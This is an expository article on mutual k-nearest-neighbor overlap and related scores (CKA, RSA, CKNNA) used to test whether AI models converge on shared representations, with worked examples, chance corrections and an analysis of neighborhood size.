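# How nearest-neighbor measures of model similarity depend on neighborhood size, dimension and scale

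## The convergence claim and the score behind it

Mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap (mutual k-NN overlap) measures how similarly two AI models arrange the same set of inputs. For each input, one lists the k other inputs closest to it in each model, then calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. The score is the average of these fractions, from 0 for no shared neighbors to 1 for identical neighbors throughout. In 2024, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it to argue that AI models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when one has learned only from pictures and the other only from text. Other groups have since repeated and extended the measurements, getting many of the same numbers but interpreting them differently.

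### Embeddings and neighbors

A neural network processes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for an input is that input's embedding at that layer. Geometrically, the embedding is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list. The number of entries is the embedding's width, which runs into the thousands in modern models.

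One can compare two models' embeddings by looking at how inputs relate to one another in each model. If "dog" lies close to "cat" and far from "jellyfish" in one model, one can check whether it does so in the other. The researcher Ilia Sucholutsky described this to a reporter as measuring "the similarity of similarities", in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Comparing embeddings entry by entry isn't useful, because the widths usually differ, and even where they match, the seventeenth number in one model has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other. Wolfram and Schein (2025) give the extreme case in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, where two networks' activations could be identical except for the order or signs of their axes.

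The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. An item's k nearest neighbors are the k other items with the highest cosine similarity to it, so they depend on which samples are searched. This set of samples is called the gallery, and n is its size.

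Wolfram and Schein fed 2,048 texts from the web to two language models made by different companies, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and looked up the ten nearest neighbors of a text about ice climbing. Seven of the ten were the same at layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma. The neighbors included a court case and a quiz about a baking show. Their best guess at the connection was that many of the texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30 of Llama the list was completely different, and it shared six entries with the list at layer 40 of Gemma. Two models can therefore share many neighbors that a person would never have picked, and which neighbors a text has in a model depends on the layer.

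### The score, worked by hand

Write $N_k^A(i)$ for the set of item i's k nearest neighbors in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ for the set in model B. Mutual k-NN overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

where the vertical bars count the items that the two sets share. The two models need not take the same kind of input. For an image model and a language model, item i is a picture together with its caption: the image model gets the picture, the language model gets the caption, and the index i ties the two embeddings together. Two such models form a cross-modal pair. Two image models, or two language models, form a same-modality pair.

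In an invented example with k = 2, both models embed six items in two dimensions. Each embedding's direction is then a single angle, and an item's nearest neighbors are the two items at the smallest angular distance from it.

| Item | Angle in image model | Two nearest | Angle in language model | Two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0° | wolf, cat | 50° | cat, horse | 1 |
| wolf | 10° | dog, cat | 0° | cat, dog | 2 |
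| cat | 25° | wolf, dog | 40° | dog, horse | 1 |
| horse | 55° | cat, cart | 70° | cart, dog | 1 |
| cart | 90° | truck, horse | 80° | horse, dog | 1 |
| truck | 105° | cart, horse | 120° | cart, horse | 2 |

Start with the dog. In the image model the wolf is 10° away (cosine 0.98), the cat 25° (0.91) and the horse 55° (0.57), so the two nearest are wolf and cat. In the language model the cat is 10° away, the horse 20°, the cart 30° and the wolf 50°, so the two nearest are cat and horse. The lists share one entry out of two, and the dog contributes 0.5. The six items share 8 entries out of a possible 12, which makes the score 0.67. (With so few items that is less impressive than it looks, since unrelated models would average 0.4.)

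The wolf's row shows that the score depends only on which animals are in the list of nearest neighbors. In the image model, the dog and the cat lie 10° and 15° from the wolf; in the language model, they lie 50° and 40° away. The distances are several times larger and the order is reversed, but the wolf still counts as perfect agreement.

A table in the original paper describes the score as "intersection over union", but the paper's own formula divides the number of shared entries by k, as do the later studies. Intersection over union would give a lower number. For two lists of ten with five shared entries, it gives 0.33 instead of 0.5, because the lists have fifteen distinct entries between them.

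### The hypothesis

The score became prominent through a claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a position paper by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). They hypothesize that neural networks, though trained with different objectives on different kinds of data, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In this analogy, the models are the prisoners, and pictures and sentences are the shadows.

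If the hypothesis holds, it affects how people should train AI models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that proponents of language-only learning have read it as support, because if every kind of data leads to the same representation, one might as well train on text, the most convenient kind. Huh and colleagues instead concluded that anyone who wants to build the best vision model should train on sentences as well as images, and they expected translation between kinds of data to become easy.

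They also gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger model can get closer to the best representation for its objective, so two large models with similar objectives should end up with similar representations. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, and they argued that this tendency grows with size, which should keep a large model from settling on a needlessly complex representation of its own.

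Behind the prose is a small piece of mathematics, and it pins down what "the same representation" would be. Imagine a world made of discrete events, in which every kind of observation corresponds to events one to one, so that each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Now consider a contrastive learner, a model that learns to tell observations that occurred close together in time from observations paired at random. Huh and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best possible embedding f for such a learner satisfies

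$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(z_a,z_b)+c$$

The left side is the inner product of the embeddings of two observations. On the right, $K_{\mathrm{PMI}}$ is the pointwise mutual information of the underlying events, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would if they were independent, and c is a constant. Only c can depend on whether the learner had pictures or sentences, and it cancels in the distances between embeddings. Two ideal learners would therefore agree on the distance between every pair of items.

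Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions do not correspond one to one. Some things can be conveyed in only one of the two forms, such as the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech" or the sight of a total solar eclipse. They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share limits how closely the models can align, but leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

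### The two experiments of 2024

In one experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with each other. They computed mutual k-NN overlap with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 validation set. They measured competence with the 19 classification tasks of VTAB, a benchmark for how well a vision model's embeddings transfer to new problems. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the overlap within each group.

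The groups that solved more tasks had higher overlap. Weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other, a pattern Huh and colleagues described by adapting Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. The make-up of the sample weakens this result a little. Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks of one design (ResNet-18), trained with one objective on 49 different image collections, some of them synthetic. Another 12 were ResNet-50s, one of them untrained, with random weights. Only the remaining 17, all vision transformers, ranged in size from tiny to giant. The experiment is good evidence that competent vision models resemble one another more than incompetent ones do, but it is thin evidence about size, because most of the variation in the sample was in training data.

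The other experiment crossed from images to language, and it is the one that later studies have mostly gone back to. The logic of crossing over is that two models trained on the same data could grow alike by picking up the same quirks of that data. Two models with no data in common, one of which has never processed a picture and the other never a sentence, have fewer quirks to share. (CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with their captions, was a deliberate exception in the line-up.)

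Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with their captions from Wikipedia, a sample now known as WIT-1024. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes from five families: one trained to classify ImageNet images, one trained to fill in masked parts of images (MAE), one trained by self-supervised learning (DINOv2), CLIP, and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which followed the same protocol, counts 204 cross-modal pairs. For each pair, Huh and colleagues computed the overlap at k = 10 between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and kept the highest value. They plotted this value against the language model's skill at predicting text, measured as 1 minus its bits per byte over four million tokens of web text.

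The points rose roughly along a line. Overlap between language and vision models was higher for better models of either kind. CLIP scored highest, as expected from its training, and lost some of its lead after fine-tuning on ImageNet. In a follow-up with newer language models, those that overlapped more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and grade-school mathematics. Huh and colleagues also summarized detailed image descriptions to various lengths and found higher overlap with the longer versions.

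The best score was 0.16, meaning that the most similar image model and language model shared on average 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbors. That is far above the 0.01 expected by chance and far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues asked whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain, and they did not claim to know.

### Two scores that use every pair

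Before settling on neighbors, Huh and colleagues had tried an older score, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. In its simplest form one subtracts the average embedding from all the embeddings in a model and then takes the inner product of every pair, which gives a square table of n rows and n columns. The other model yields a table of the same size, whatever its width. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each treated as one long list of numbers:

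$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\|\bar K_A\|\,\|\bar K_B\|}$$

Here $\bar K_A$ and $\bar K_B$ are the two tables. The score is 1 when the tables are proportional, and rotating or uniformly enlarging a whole set of embeddings does not change the score.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it as characterizing a brain region or computational model by the table of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. To compare two AI models, one lists the distances between all pairs of items in each model and computes the rank correlation of the two lists. RSA is high when the models put the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike.

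For the six items above, CKA is about 0.78, RSA is about 0.46, and neighbor overlap is 0.67. RSA is low because it reflects every change in how the pairs rank by closeness. Dog and wolf, the closest of the fifteen pairs in the image model, fall to the middle of the language model's ranking, while dog and cart move from third-farthest to among the five closest. All three scores are computed from the same twelve arrows, but their magnitudes are not directly comparable, as Gröger and colleagues note of CKA and neighbor overlap.

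Huh and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring nearest neighbors to CKA. First, CKA had shown only "a very weak trend of alignment between models", even among models of the same modality. Second, CKA depends on exactly how similar unrelated items are, which may not matter. In their example, two models could both represent oranges and Bill Gates very well but place them at different distances from each other. Mutual k-NN overlap was a variant of existing measures, some of which are collected in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). Huh and colleagues also showed how to derive it from CKA, by keeping only the pairs that are near neighbors in both models (a version they named CKNNA) and then weighting those pairs equally.

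The point about oranges is sensible, and would have been just as sensible before anyone ran an experiment. The weak trend is a more awkward reason for changing scores, because a researcher who drops a score that shows little and adopts one that shows more gives the hypothesis an extra chance to succeed. Huh and colleagues did report the change openly, and they published results for the alternative scores, most of which ranked pairs of vision models in much the same order. But Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, interpret the link between performance and alignment as limited to neighbor overlap. The case for convergence therefore depends heavily on what this one score measures.

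### From a rising score to convergence

Spelled out, the inference runs as follows.

1. Mutual k-NN overlap between separately trained models rises with model scale.
2. The measuring procedure does not itself produce the rise.
3. A higher score means that the two models share more structure.
4. The structure they share is what "convergence" names: a common representation of the world.

If all four hold, separately trained models are moving toward a common representation as they scale. It would still be unclear whether they will ever reach one, since the score has only risen to 0.16, far below its maximum.

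The premises can fail separately. If the procedure itself produces the rise in the score, there is no finding to interpret. If the shared structure is real but modest, the finding stands and only needs a weaker name.

Koepke and colleagues dispute the rise itself for recent language models. They also doubt that it reflects much shared structure, because in a gallery of about a thousand items two models may pick the same neighbor only because nothing closer is available. Gröger and colleagues question the procedure. Larger models tend to have wider embeddings and more layers to choose from, and either can raise the similarity score between unrelated representations, so researchers need to check how much of the trend remains after correcting for these effects. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a rise in one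 similarity score does not by itself imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry, so researchers need to specify which relations the score compares.

In the 2024 mathematics, ideal learners agree on all distances, but the experiments measured only which items were among the ten nearest neighbors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders the possible tests of agreement from strong to weak, with agreement on all distances at the top and neighbor overlap near the bottom. Two models that agree on every distance must have the same neighbors, but models with the same neighbors can still disagree on distances, as the wolf's row showed on a small scale. Shared neighbors would therefore appear if the convergence hypothesis were true, but also if only something much weaker were true.

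*Reality and Practice*, a philosophical reply to the 2024 paper, raises a further objection, about the word "reality". It accepts the measured convergence but disputes the Platonic reading of it. The mathematics compares only relations among items, and the ideal learners recover a statistic of which observations occur together. On this view, Huh and colleagues added the idea of a shared ideal behind the data, and the mathematics works equally well without it.

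## How much agreement chance alone produces

Two unrelated models would have averaged 0.4 in the six-item example. The chance level is far lower in a large sample, but it is never zero, and a score such as 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level for that sample.

### Two random lists

Take one item, a captioned photograph of a dog, in a gallery of n items. The image model picks k neighbors for it from the other n − 1. If the language model's embeddings have nothing to do with the image model's, then the language model's list is equally likely to be any set of k items, whatever the image model picked. Each of the image model's picks therefore has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the language model's list too. With k picks, the expected number of shared neighbors is k²/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives the chance level:

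$$c=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

Every item has the same expected overlap, so this is also the expected score for the whole gallery. For the six items it is 2/5, the 0.4 above. Gröger and colleagues prove the formula for items drawn independently from one distribution, provided that no distances tie or ties are broken at random. The formula does not depend on the width of the embeddings, whereas the chance level of CKA rises with width.

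| Gallery size n | Neighborhood size k | Expected shared neighbors per item | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.098 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 9.8 | 0.098 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

The number of neighbors an item shares by chance follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many marked balls turn up in a handful drawn from an urn without replacement. The probability of exactly h shared neighbors is

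$$P(h)=\binom{k}{h}\binom{n-1-k}{k-h}\bigg/\binom{n-1}{k}$$

With k = 10 and n = 1,024, about 91% of items share no neighbors, 9% share one, and fewer than 0.5% share two or more.

As k approaches n − 1, each neighbor list includes nearly every other item, so the score approaches 1 for any pair of models. Some overlap becomes unavoidable well before that. Two lists of 900 items out of 1,023 must have at least 777 in common, so the score cannot fall below 0.86, and unrelated models average 0.88. A high score at a large k is therefore evidence of similarity only if it remains high after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

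### Subtracting chance

The simplest correction rescales the raw score s so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

At n = 1,024 and k = 10, correcting for chance lowers a raw score of 0.16 to 0.152. The reduction is c(1 − s)/(1 − c), where s is the raw score and c is the score expected by chance. At this n and k, it is below 0.01 for every possible score. Koepke and colleagues apply the same correction, with n in place of n − 1, and find that it moves their scores by at most about 0.009 and changes none of their trends. The correction matters more for larger neighborhoods. At k = 100 and the same n, a raw score of 0.30 falls to 0.22.

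All model pairs scored on the same gallery with the same k have the same chance level c. Correcting for chance therefore rescales all their scores by the same linear function, which changes neither the ranking of the pairs nor the correlation between their scores and model skill. So if one compares a fixed layer of each model, the chance level cannot explain why neighbor overlap rises with scale. This conclusion does not carry over to scores that take the best of many layer pairs.

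### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues instead estimate chance agreement from the data, using a procedure that works for any similarity score. For a single pair of layers, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the score s for the true pairing of pictures and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture gets the caption of a random item, and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
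3. Sort all 201 scores, including s, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold t. This is the 95th percentile.
4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s does not exceed t.

Shuffling changes which picture each caption is assigned to, but leaves the distances within each model unchanged. For neighbor overlap, the procedure therefore takes little compute, since the computer finds the neighbor lists once and then only relabels them. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles because they found that the threshold settles after about 50 and the calibrated score after 100 to 200.

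For neighbor overlap, the average over all possible shuffles is exactly k/(n − 1), however the embeddings are arranged, because a random shuffle gives every pair of items the same probability of landing on a neighboring pair. Shuffling also shows the spread around that average, which the formula does not give. If the overlaps of different items varied independently, the score of two unrelated models at n = 1,024 and k = 10 would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, and the threshold t would be about 0.011. Real overlaps are not independent, because when the wolf is on the dog's neighbor list, the dog is probably on the wolf's, and some items appear on many lists. Shuffling preserves these features, so the threshold accounts for them without a separate model.

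A threshold of 0.011 turns 0.16 into roughly 0.15, close to the simple correction's result. The two methods differ mainly at the low end of the scale. The simple correction gives unrelated pairs an average of zero, with many slightly negative, while calibration sets at least 95% of them to exactly zero and may do the same to a pair with a real but very weak relationship. Gröger and colleagues also tried subtracting the shuffled average, with and without the rescaling, and both versions removed the baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation to get a z-score worked less well, because z-scores are unreliable when the shuffled scores are skewed.

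### When a shuffle is a fair comparison

If the two models are unrelated, the true pairing is just one more shuffle, so s is equally likely to land in any of the 201 places. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so s exceeds it with probability 10/201, just under 5%, and stays at or below it about 95% of the time.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the two sets of embeddings are unrelated, reassigning the captions leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Samples that come in groups can violate this assumption. Suppose 1,024 captioned pictures come from 32 photo albums of 32 pictures each. The image model places each album's pictures together because they share the same lighting, and the language model places their captions together because the same person wrote them. Inside an album, the two arrangements are unrelated. Each picture's ten nearest neighbors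 then come from the 31 other pictures in its album, and the overlap between the two models' lists averages 10/31, or 0.32. A free shuffle breaks up the albums and gives a threshold near 0.01, so the calibrated score is about 0.3, even though the models agree only on which album each picture came from.

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the shuffle so that it preserves the grouping, for instance by moving captions only within their own album. This raises the baseline to 0.32 and lowers the calibrated score to about zero. Whether to restrict the shuffle depends on what should count as agreement. Albums reflect only how someone happened to collect the pictures. If the groups were dogs, trucks and churches, many people would say that putting the same things together is the agreement they want to measure, and a shuffle within groups would remove it from the calibrated score. For WIT-1024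 the choice is hard even to pose, because the sample has no category labels.

Gröger and colleagues add on their project page that calibration cannot make up for poorly chosen test data or a biased selection of models.

### Above chance and well aligned

With a thousand items, even very weak agreement is easy to distinguish from chance. If items varied independently, a score of 0.02, meaning two shared neighbors for every ten items, would lie about ten standard deviations above chance. Gröger and colleagues found that all 204 of their cross-modal pairs were significant at the 5% level, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. The same was true of CKA, whose calibrated scores did not rise with model size. A significant result shows that two models have something in common but gives very little information about how much, and because every pair is significant,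 the test cannot separate stronger pairs from weaker ones.

Dividing a score by its chance level can also mislead, because the ratio can be large even when two models share few neighbors. When Koepke and colleagues searched a gallery of 15 million items with k = 10, an image model and a language model had an overlap of 0.008. Chance there is 10 in 15 million, or about 0.00000067, so the measured overlap is about 12,000 times chance. (Koepke and colleagues print a factor of about 800, which is what 0.008 would give in a gallery of one million.) Yet more than 99% of the neighbors differ, with an average of one shared neighbor for every twelve or thirteen items.

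One way to picture both numbers at once is to imagine that the two models narrow the 15 million items down to the same 1,250 candidates and then pick ten each with no further agreement. Their lists would overlap by 10/1,250, which is 0.008. The narrowing is by a factor of 12,000, and it takes a good deal of common structure to achieve that. Within the 1,250, there is no agreement left. (The picture is idealized, since a few items with near-duplicates in the gallery may supply most of the matches.)

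The maximum possible ratio also grows with the gallery. At k = 10, identical models would score 102 times chance with 1,024 items and 1.5 million times chance with 15 million. The same two models overlapped by 0.135 on WIT-1024, which is 14 times chance. From the small gallery to the large one, their overlap fell to about a seventeenth of its value while the ratio to chance rose more than 800-fold, so a writer could report the same measurements as either a large drop or a large rise in agreement. Koepke and colleagues argue that the ratio is the wrong quantity for judging convergence, because identical representations would agree on neighbors at every neighborhood fraction. That seems right for the claim that models are approaching one representation, but 12,000 times chance is strong evidence for the weaker claim that they have learned some of the same structure.

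### Earlier encounters with the same problem

Statisticians counted shared neighbors long before anyone used the count to compare neural networks. In *Graph-Theoretic Measures of Multivariate Association and Prediction*, Friedman and Rafsky (1983) used it to test whether two sets of measurements on the same objects are related, even when the relationship doesn't steadily rise or fall. As *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) describes the method, one draws a graph for each set of measurements, linking every object to its k nearest neighbors, and counts the links that appear in both graphs. Friedman and Rafsky derived the mean and variance of this count over all reassignments of the objects, the same kind of shuffle that Gröger and colleagues use. According to *Discovering and deciphering relationships across disparate data modalities*,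 the nearest-neighbor methods of that period performed poorly in practice because they were sensitive to the settings a user chose.

The score and its chance correction appeared in research on dimension reduction, which compresses data with thousands of coordinates into a map of two or three dimensions. A good map should keep each item's neighbors. Chen and Buja (2009), in *Local Multidimensional Scaling for Nonlinear Dimension Reduction, Graph Drawing and Proximity Analysis*, measured how well a map does this with the same formula as mutual k-NN overlap, comparing the original data with the map instead of comparing two models. They derived the chance level from the hypergeometric distribution and subtracted it from the score. On 698 images of a sculpted face, the raw score rose to 1 as k approached the sample size, while the corrected score peaked clearly at k = 8.

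Lee and Verleysen's *Quality assessment of nonlinear dimensionality reduction based on K-ary neighborhoods* adopted the same baseline and used the raw overlap itself as a quality measure. A later version also rescales the result. Its formula, which Kraemer's *R_NX* documents for the statistics language R, is algebraically identical to (s − c)/(1 − c). R Documentation's *Method R_NX* credits the formula to a 2013 paper by Lee and colleagues. Dimension reduction therefore already had a debiasing method for this score, although Gröger and colleagues write that neighborhood scores had none comparable to those for CKA.

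Chen and Buja also noted that neighbor overlap can be statistically significant without being large. They objected to another group's conversion of overlap into z-scores because even weak structure is overwhelmingly significant against random overlap, which makes the z-scores extreme in most applications. On 1,965 video frames of a man's face, subtracting the overlap expected by chance barely changed their curves for k up to 150. They therefore switched to a harder baseline, the overlap achieved by ordinary multidimensional scaling, an older method that tries to preserve all distances at once. Against that baseline, two of the settings they tried for their own method scored below zero.

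## Changing the neighborhood size in a fixed sample

Chen and Buja plotted their corrected score as a curve over a range of k, but studies of convergence mostly report it only at k = 10. Other values of k can give quite different scores for the same embeddings, as the example of the six animals and vehicles shows. At k = 1, only the truck has the same nearest neighbor in both models (the cart), so the score is 0.17, slightly below the chance level of 0.20. The score rises to 0.67 at k = 2 and 0.88 at k = 4, and it has to be 1 at k = 5 because each item's neighborhood then includes all the others.

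Koepke and colleagues report that the vision model DINOv2-base and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, which overlapped by 0.135 on WIT-1024 at k = 10, overlapped by only 0.058 at k = 1. That means about 59 of the 1,024 items have the same nearest neighbor in both models, compared with one expected by chance. Even after subtracting chance, the two models agree less on the closest item than on the ten closest.

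These are levels of agreement for one pair of models, but the convergence claim is about a trend across pairs, which could be stronger at one k than at another. Two groups have tested whether the strength of the trend depends on k by changing k while keeping the sample fixed.

### A score between CKA and neighbor overlap

Huh and colleagues did their sweep with CKNNA, the version of CKA restricted to near neighbors. Let $m^A_{ij}$ be 1 if item j is among the k nearest neighbors of item i in model A, and 0 otherwise. Let $\bar K^A_{ij}$ be the inner product of items i and j in model A, minus the average inner product of item i with the whole sample. With the same notation for model B,

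$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} m^A_{ij}\,m^B_{ij}\,\bar K^A_{ij}\,\bar K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} m^A_{ij}\,(\bar K^A_{ij})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} m^B_{ij}\,(\bar K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

The numerator includes only pairs that are neighbors in both models. The denominator uses each model's own neighbors, so two identical models score 1. (The 2024 paper's formula for the neighbor condition has a slip in its indices, which makes it test whether an item is its own neighbor. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) prints it correctly.)

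When k covers the whole sample, every m is 1 and CKNNA becomes CKA, except that it leaves out the pairing of each item with itself. Keeping k small and replacing every $\bar K$ with 1 turns CKNNA into mutual k-NN overlap, because the numerator then counts the shared neighbor-list entries and the denominator is nk.

For the six items at k = 2, CKNNA is 0.73, between the neighbor overlap of 0.67 and the CKA of 0.78. Neighbor overlap weights the eight shared list entries equally. In CKNNA, the entry that puts the cart near the truck contributes 31% of the numerator, while the entry that puts the cart near the horse contributes 1.5%. In the image model, the horse is fairly close to all the other items (average cosine 0.77), so its cosine of 0.82 with the cart is only slightly above its average. The truck is far from most items (average 0.41) but very close to the cart (0.97).

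CKNNA therefore still depends on how close the neighbors are, relative to everything else. Its value also depends on the order of two steps in the calculation. Huh and colleagues center the inner products before discarding the pairs that are not neighbors, while Gröger and colleagues center them afterwards. The two versions can give different values for the same embeddings, so comparisons between the two papers should use trends rather than absolute values.

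### The 2024 sweep

Huh and colleagues computed CKNNA on the cross-modal pairs for several values of k up to 1,000, including 100, 200, 500 and 800. For each family of vision models, they plotted the scores against the language models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At small k, better language models scored higher across the vision families. At large k, they found the pattern "less conclusive", and its direction depended more on how the vision model had been trained.

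This supports their decision to look at near neighbors, but the plot cannot show how large the effect is at any k. For each k, they shifted the scores so that the smallest model sits at zero, and then divided by the standard deviation of the scores. (The caption says the smallest language model, the text the smallest vision model.) Dividing by the standard deviation makes curves with very different ranges fit on one axis, and removes the range in the process. Here are two invented sets of scores for five language models, ordered from weakest to strongest:

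| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total rise | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven climb | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 3.0 |
| Early plateau | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.6 |

The climb is more than two and a half times as large as the rise to the plateau, but after standardization the two reach nearly the same height. Adding 0.3 to every score in a set, or dividing them all by a hundred, would not change the standardized curve. The 2024 plot does show that better language models score higher more *consistently* when k is small. The raw scores are needed to tell whether they share many more neighbors or only slightly more.

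The sweep has influenced what other researchers measure. For instance, *Efficient Generative Model Training via Embedded Representation Warmup* (2025) reports CKNNA at k = 10 on 10,000 ImageNet images, citing Huh and colleagues' observation of better alignment at smaller k. This is a sensible way to pick a sensitive setting, but results at k = 10 from later papers are not independent evidence that it is the right setting, since researchers chose it because alignment looked better there.

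### The 2026 sweep

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with neighbor overlap itself, on WIT-1024 and the 204 cross-modal pairs, at k = 10, 20, 50 and 100. They report how strongly each score correlates with the language models' ranking by skill at predicting text, before and after calibrating by shuffling. Both the real and the shuffled scores are the highest over all pairs of layers. They did the same for CKNNA and for cycle-kNN, which counts an item as consistent if at least one of its neighbors in one model has it as a neighbor in the other.

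| Score | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-NN overlap, raw | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mutual k-NN overlap, calibrated | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, raw and calibrated | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Cycle-kNN, raw | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Cycle-kNN, calibrated | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

By this measure, k hardly matters. The correlations fall from 0.85 to 0.79 as k approaches 100, but they are based on only twelve language models, so a drop this small is weak evidence that k has an effect.

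Cycle-kNN drops the most, which is to be expected because items pass more easily as k grows. Gröger and colleagues describe it as stricter than neighbor overlap, but an item needs only one successful round trip out of k to pass. If all the neighbor lists were random, about 9% of the items would pass at k = 10 and more than 99.99% at k = 100. Real lists are not random, and items that appear on few lists are less likely to pass. Still, when nearly every item would pass by chance, the score has little room to separate good models from bad ones.

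The 2024 and 2026 results are harder to reconcile at large k. Huh and colleagues found little trend as k approached the whole sample, where CKNNA becomes CKA. In the 2026 results, raw linear CKA correlates with model ranking at 0.86, as strongly as neighbor overlap does. Self-pairs may explain part of the discrepancy. CKNNA leaves them out, as does unbiased CKA, which correlates at only 0.65 before calibration. Neither paper tests this explanation.

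### Why the correlation holds while the trend flattens

Gröger and colleagues' plots appear to vary more with neighborhood size than their correlations do. At k = 10, neighbor overlap rises with language-model rank, both before and after calibration. At k = 100, the curve is flatter, and the raw scores level off among the larger models.

There is no contradiction, as the two invented sets of scores show. Number the language models from 1 to 5 and fit a straight line to each set. The uneven climb gains 0.016 per model and the early plateau 0.007. The correlation with rank is 0.85 in both. In the first set, the third model's dip keeps the correlation below 1. In the second, the cause is the plateau, where the last three models are identical. The general relation is

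$$\text{slope}=r\cdot\frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

where r is the correlation, $s_y$ the standard deviation of the scores and $s_x$ that of the ranks. The language models are the same at every k, so $s_x$ is fixed. If the scores bunch together at large k, $s_y$ shrinks and the slope shrinks with it, while r can stay where it was. The same relation explains the 2024 plot. Once the scores have been divided by $s_y$, the slope that remains is just the correlation divided by $s_x$.

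A paper on convergence should report both the correlation and the slope. The correlation measures how reliably better language models have higher scores. The slope measures how much the score rises as language models improve, which is needed to judge whether models are closing a gap. A correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a rise of 0.08 or 0.0008, and a steep slope with a low correlation might come from one or two unusual models. Readers also need to see the individual points, because a straight line through the early plateau suggests continuing growth where there is none.

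Agreement on the ten nearest neighbors can grow while agreement on the hundred nearest stays the same, even though the hundred include the ten. Take the ten pictures that an image model places nearest to a picture of a dog. Suppose a small language model has two of them in its own top ten and six more in places 11 to 100, while a larger language model has three in its top ten and five in places 11 to 100. The overlap at k = 10 rises from 0.2 to 0.3. At k = 100, these ten pictures contribute eight shared neighbors for both models, so they leave the score unchanged. The gain at k = 10 comes from ordering the top 100 more like the image model does.

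### Whether another score would give the same answer

In the 2024 paper, Huh and colleagues compared mutual k-NN overlap with other similarity scores for the 78 vision models, using several settings and batch sizes (the batch is the gallery). The other scores included CKA and its unbiased version, CKNNA, cycle-kNN, and two scores that also account for the order of the neighbors. They computed the rank correlation between every pair of scores, and most were high, which might seem to make the choice of k and of score unimportant.

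The reported p-values, all below 10⁻¹⁰⁴, add little because 78 models make 3,003 pairs, and with that many pairs even a rank correlation of 0.4 would produce a p-value this small. The correlations are more informative, and for vision models they suggest that different scores rank the pairs similarly.

Pairs of a vision model and a language model are harder to rank than pairs of vision models. The 78 vision models range from an untrained network to close relatives within one family, so some pairs are nearly unrelated and others nearly the same. Almost any reasonable measure will put those in the right order. The cross-modal pairs all score between 0 and 0.16 at k = 10, so small differences between measures can reorder them. When Huh and colleagues tried alternative measures on cross-modal pairs, the result depended on the measure and on what the vision model had been trained to do.

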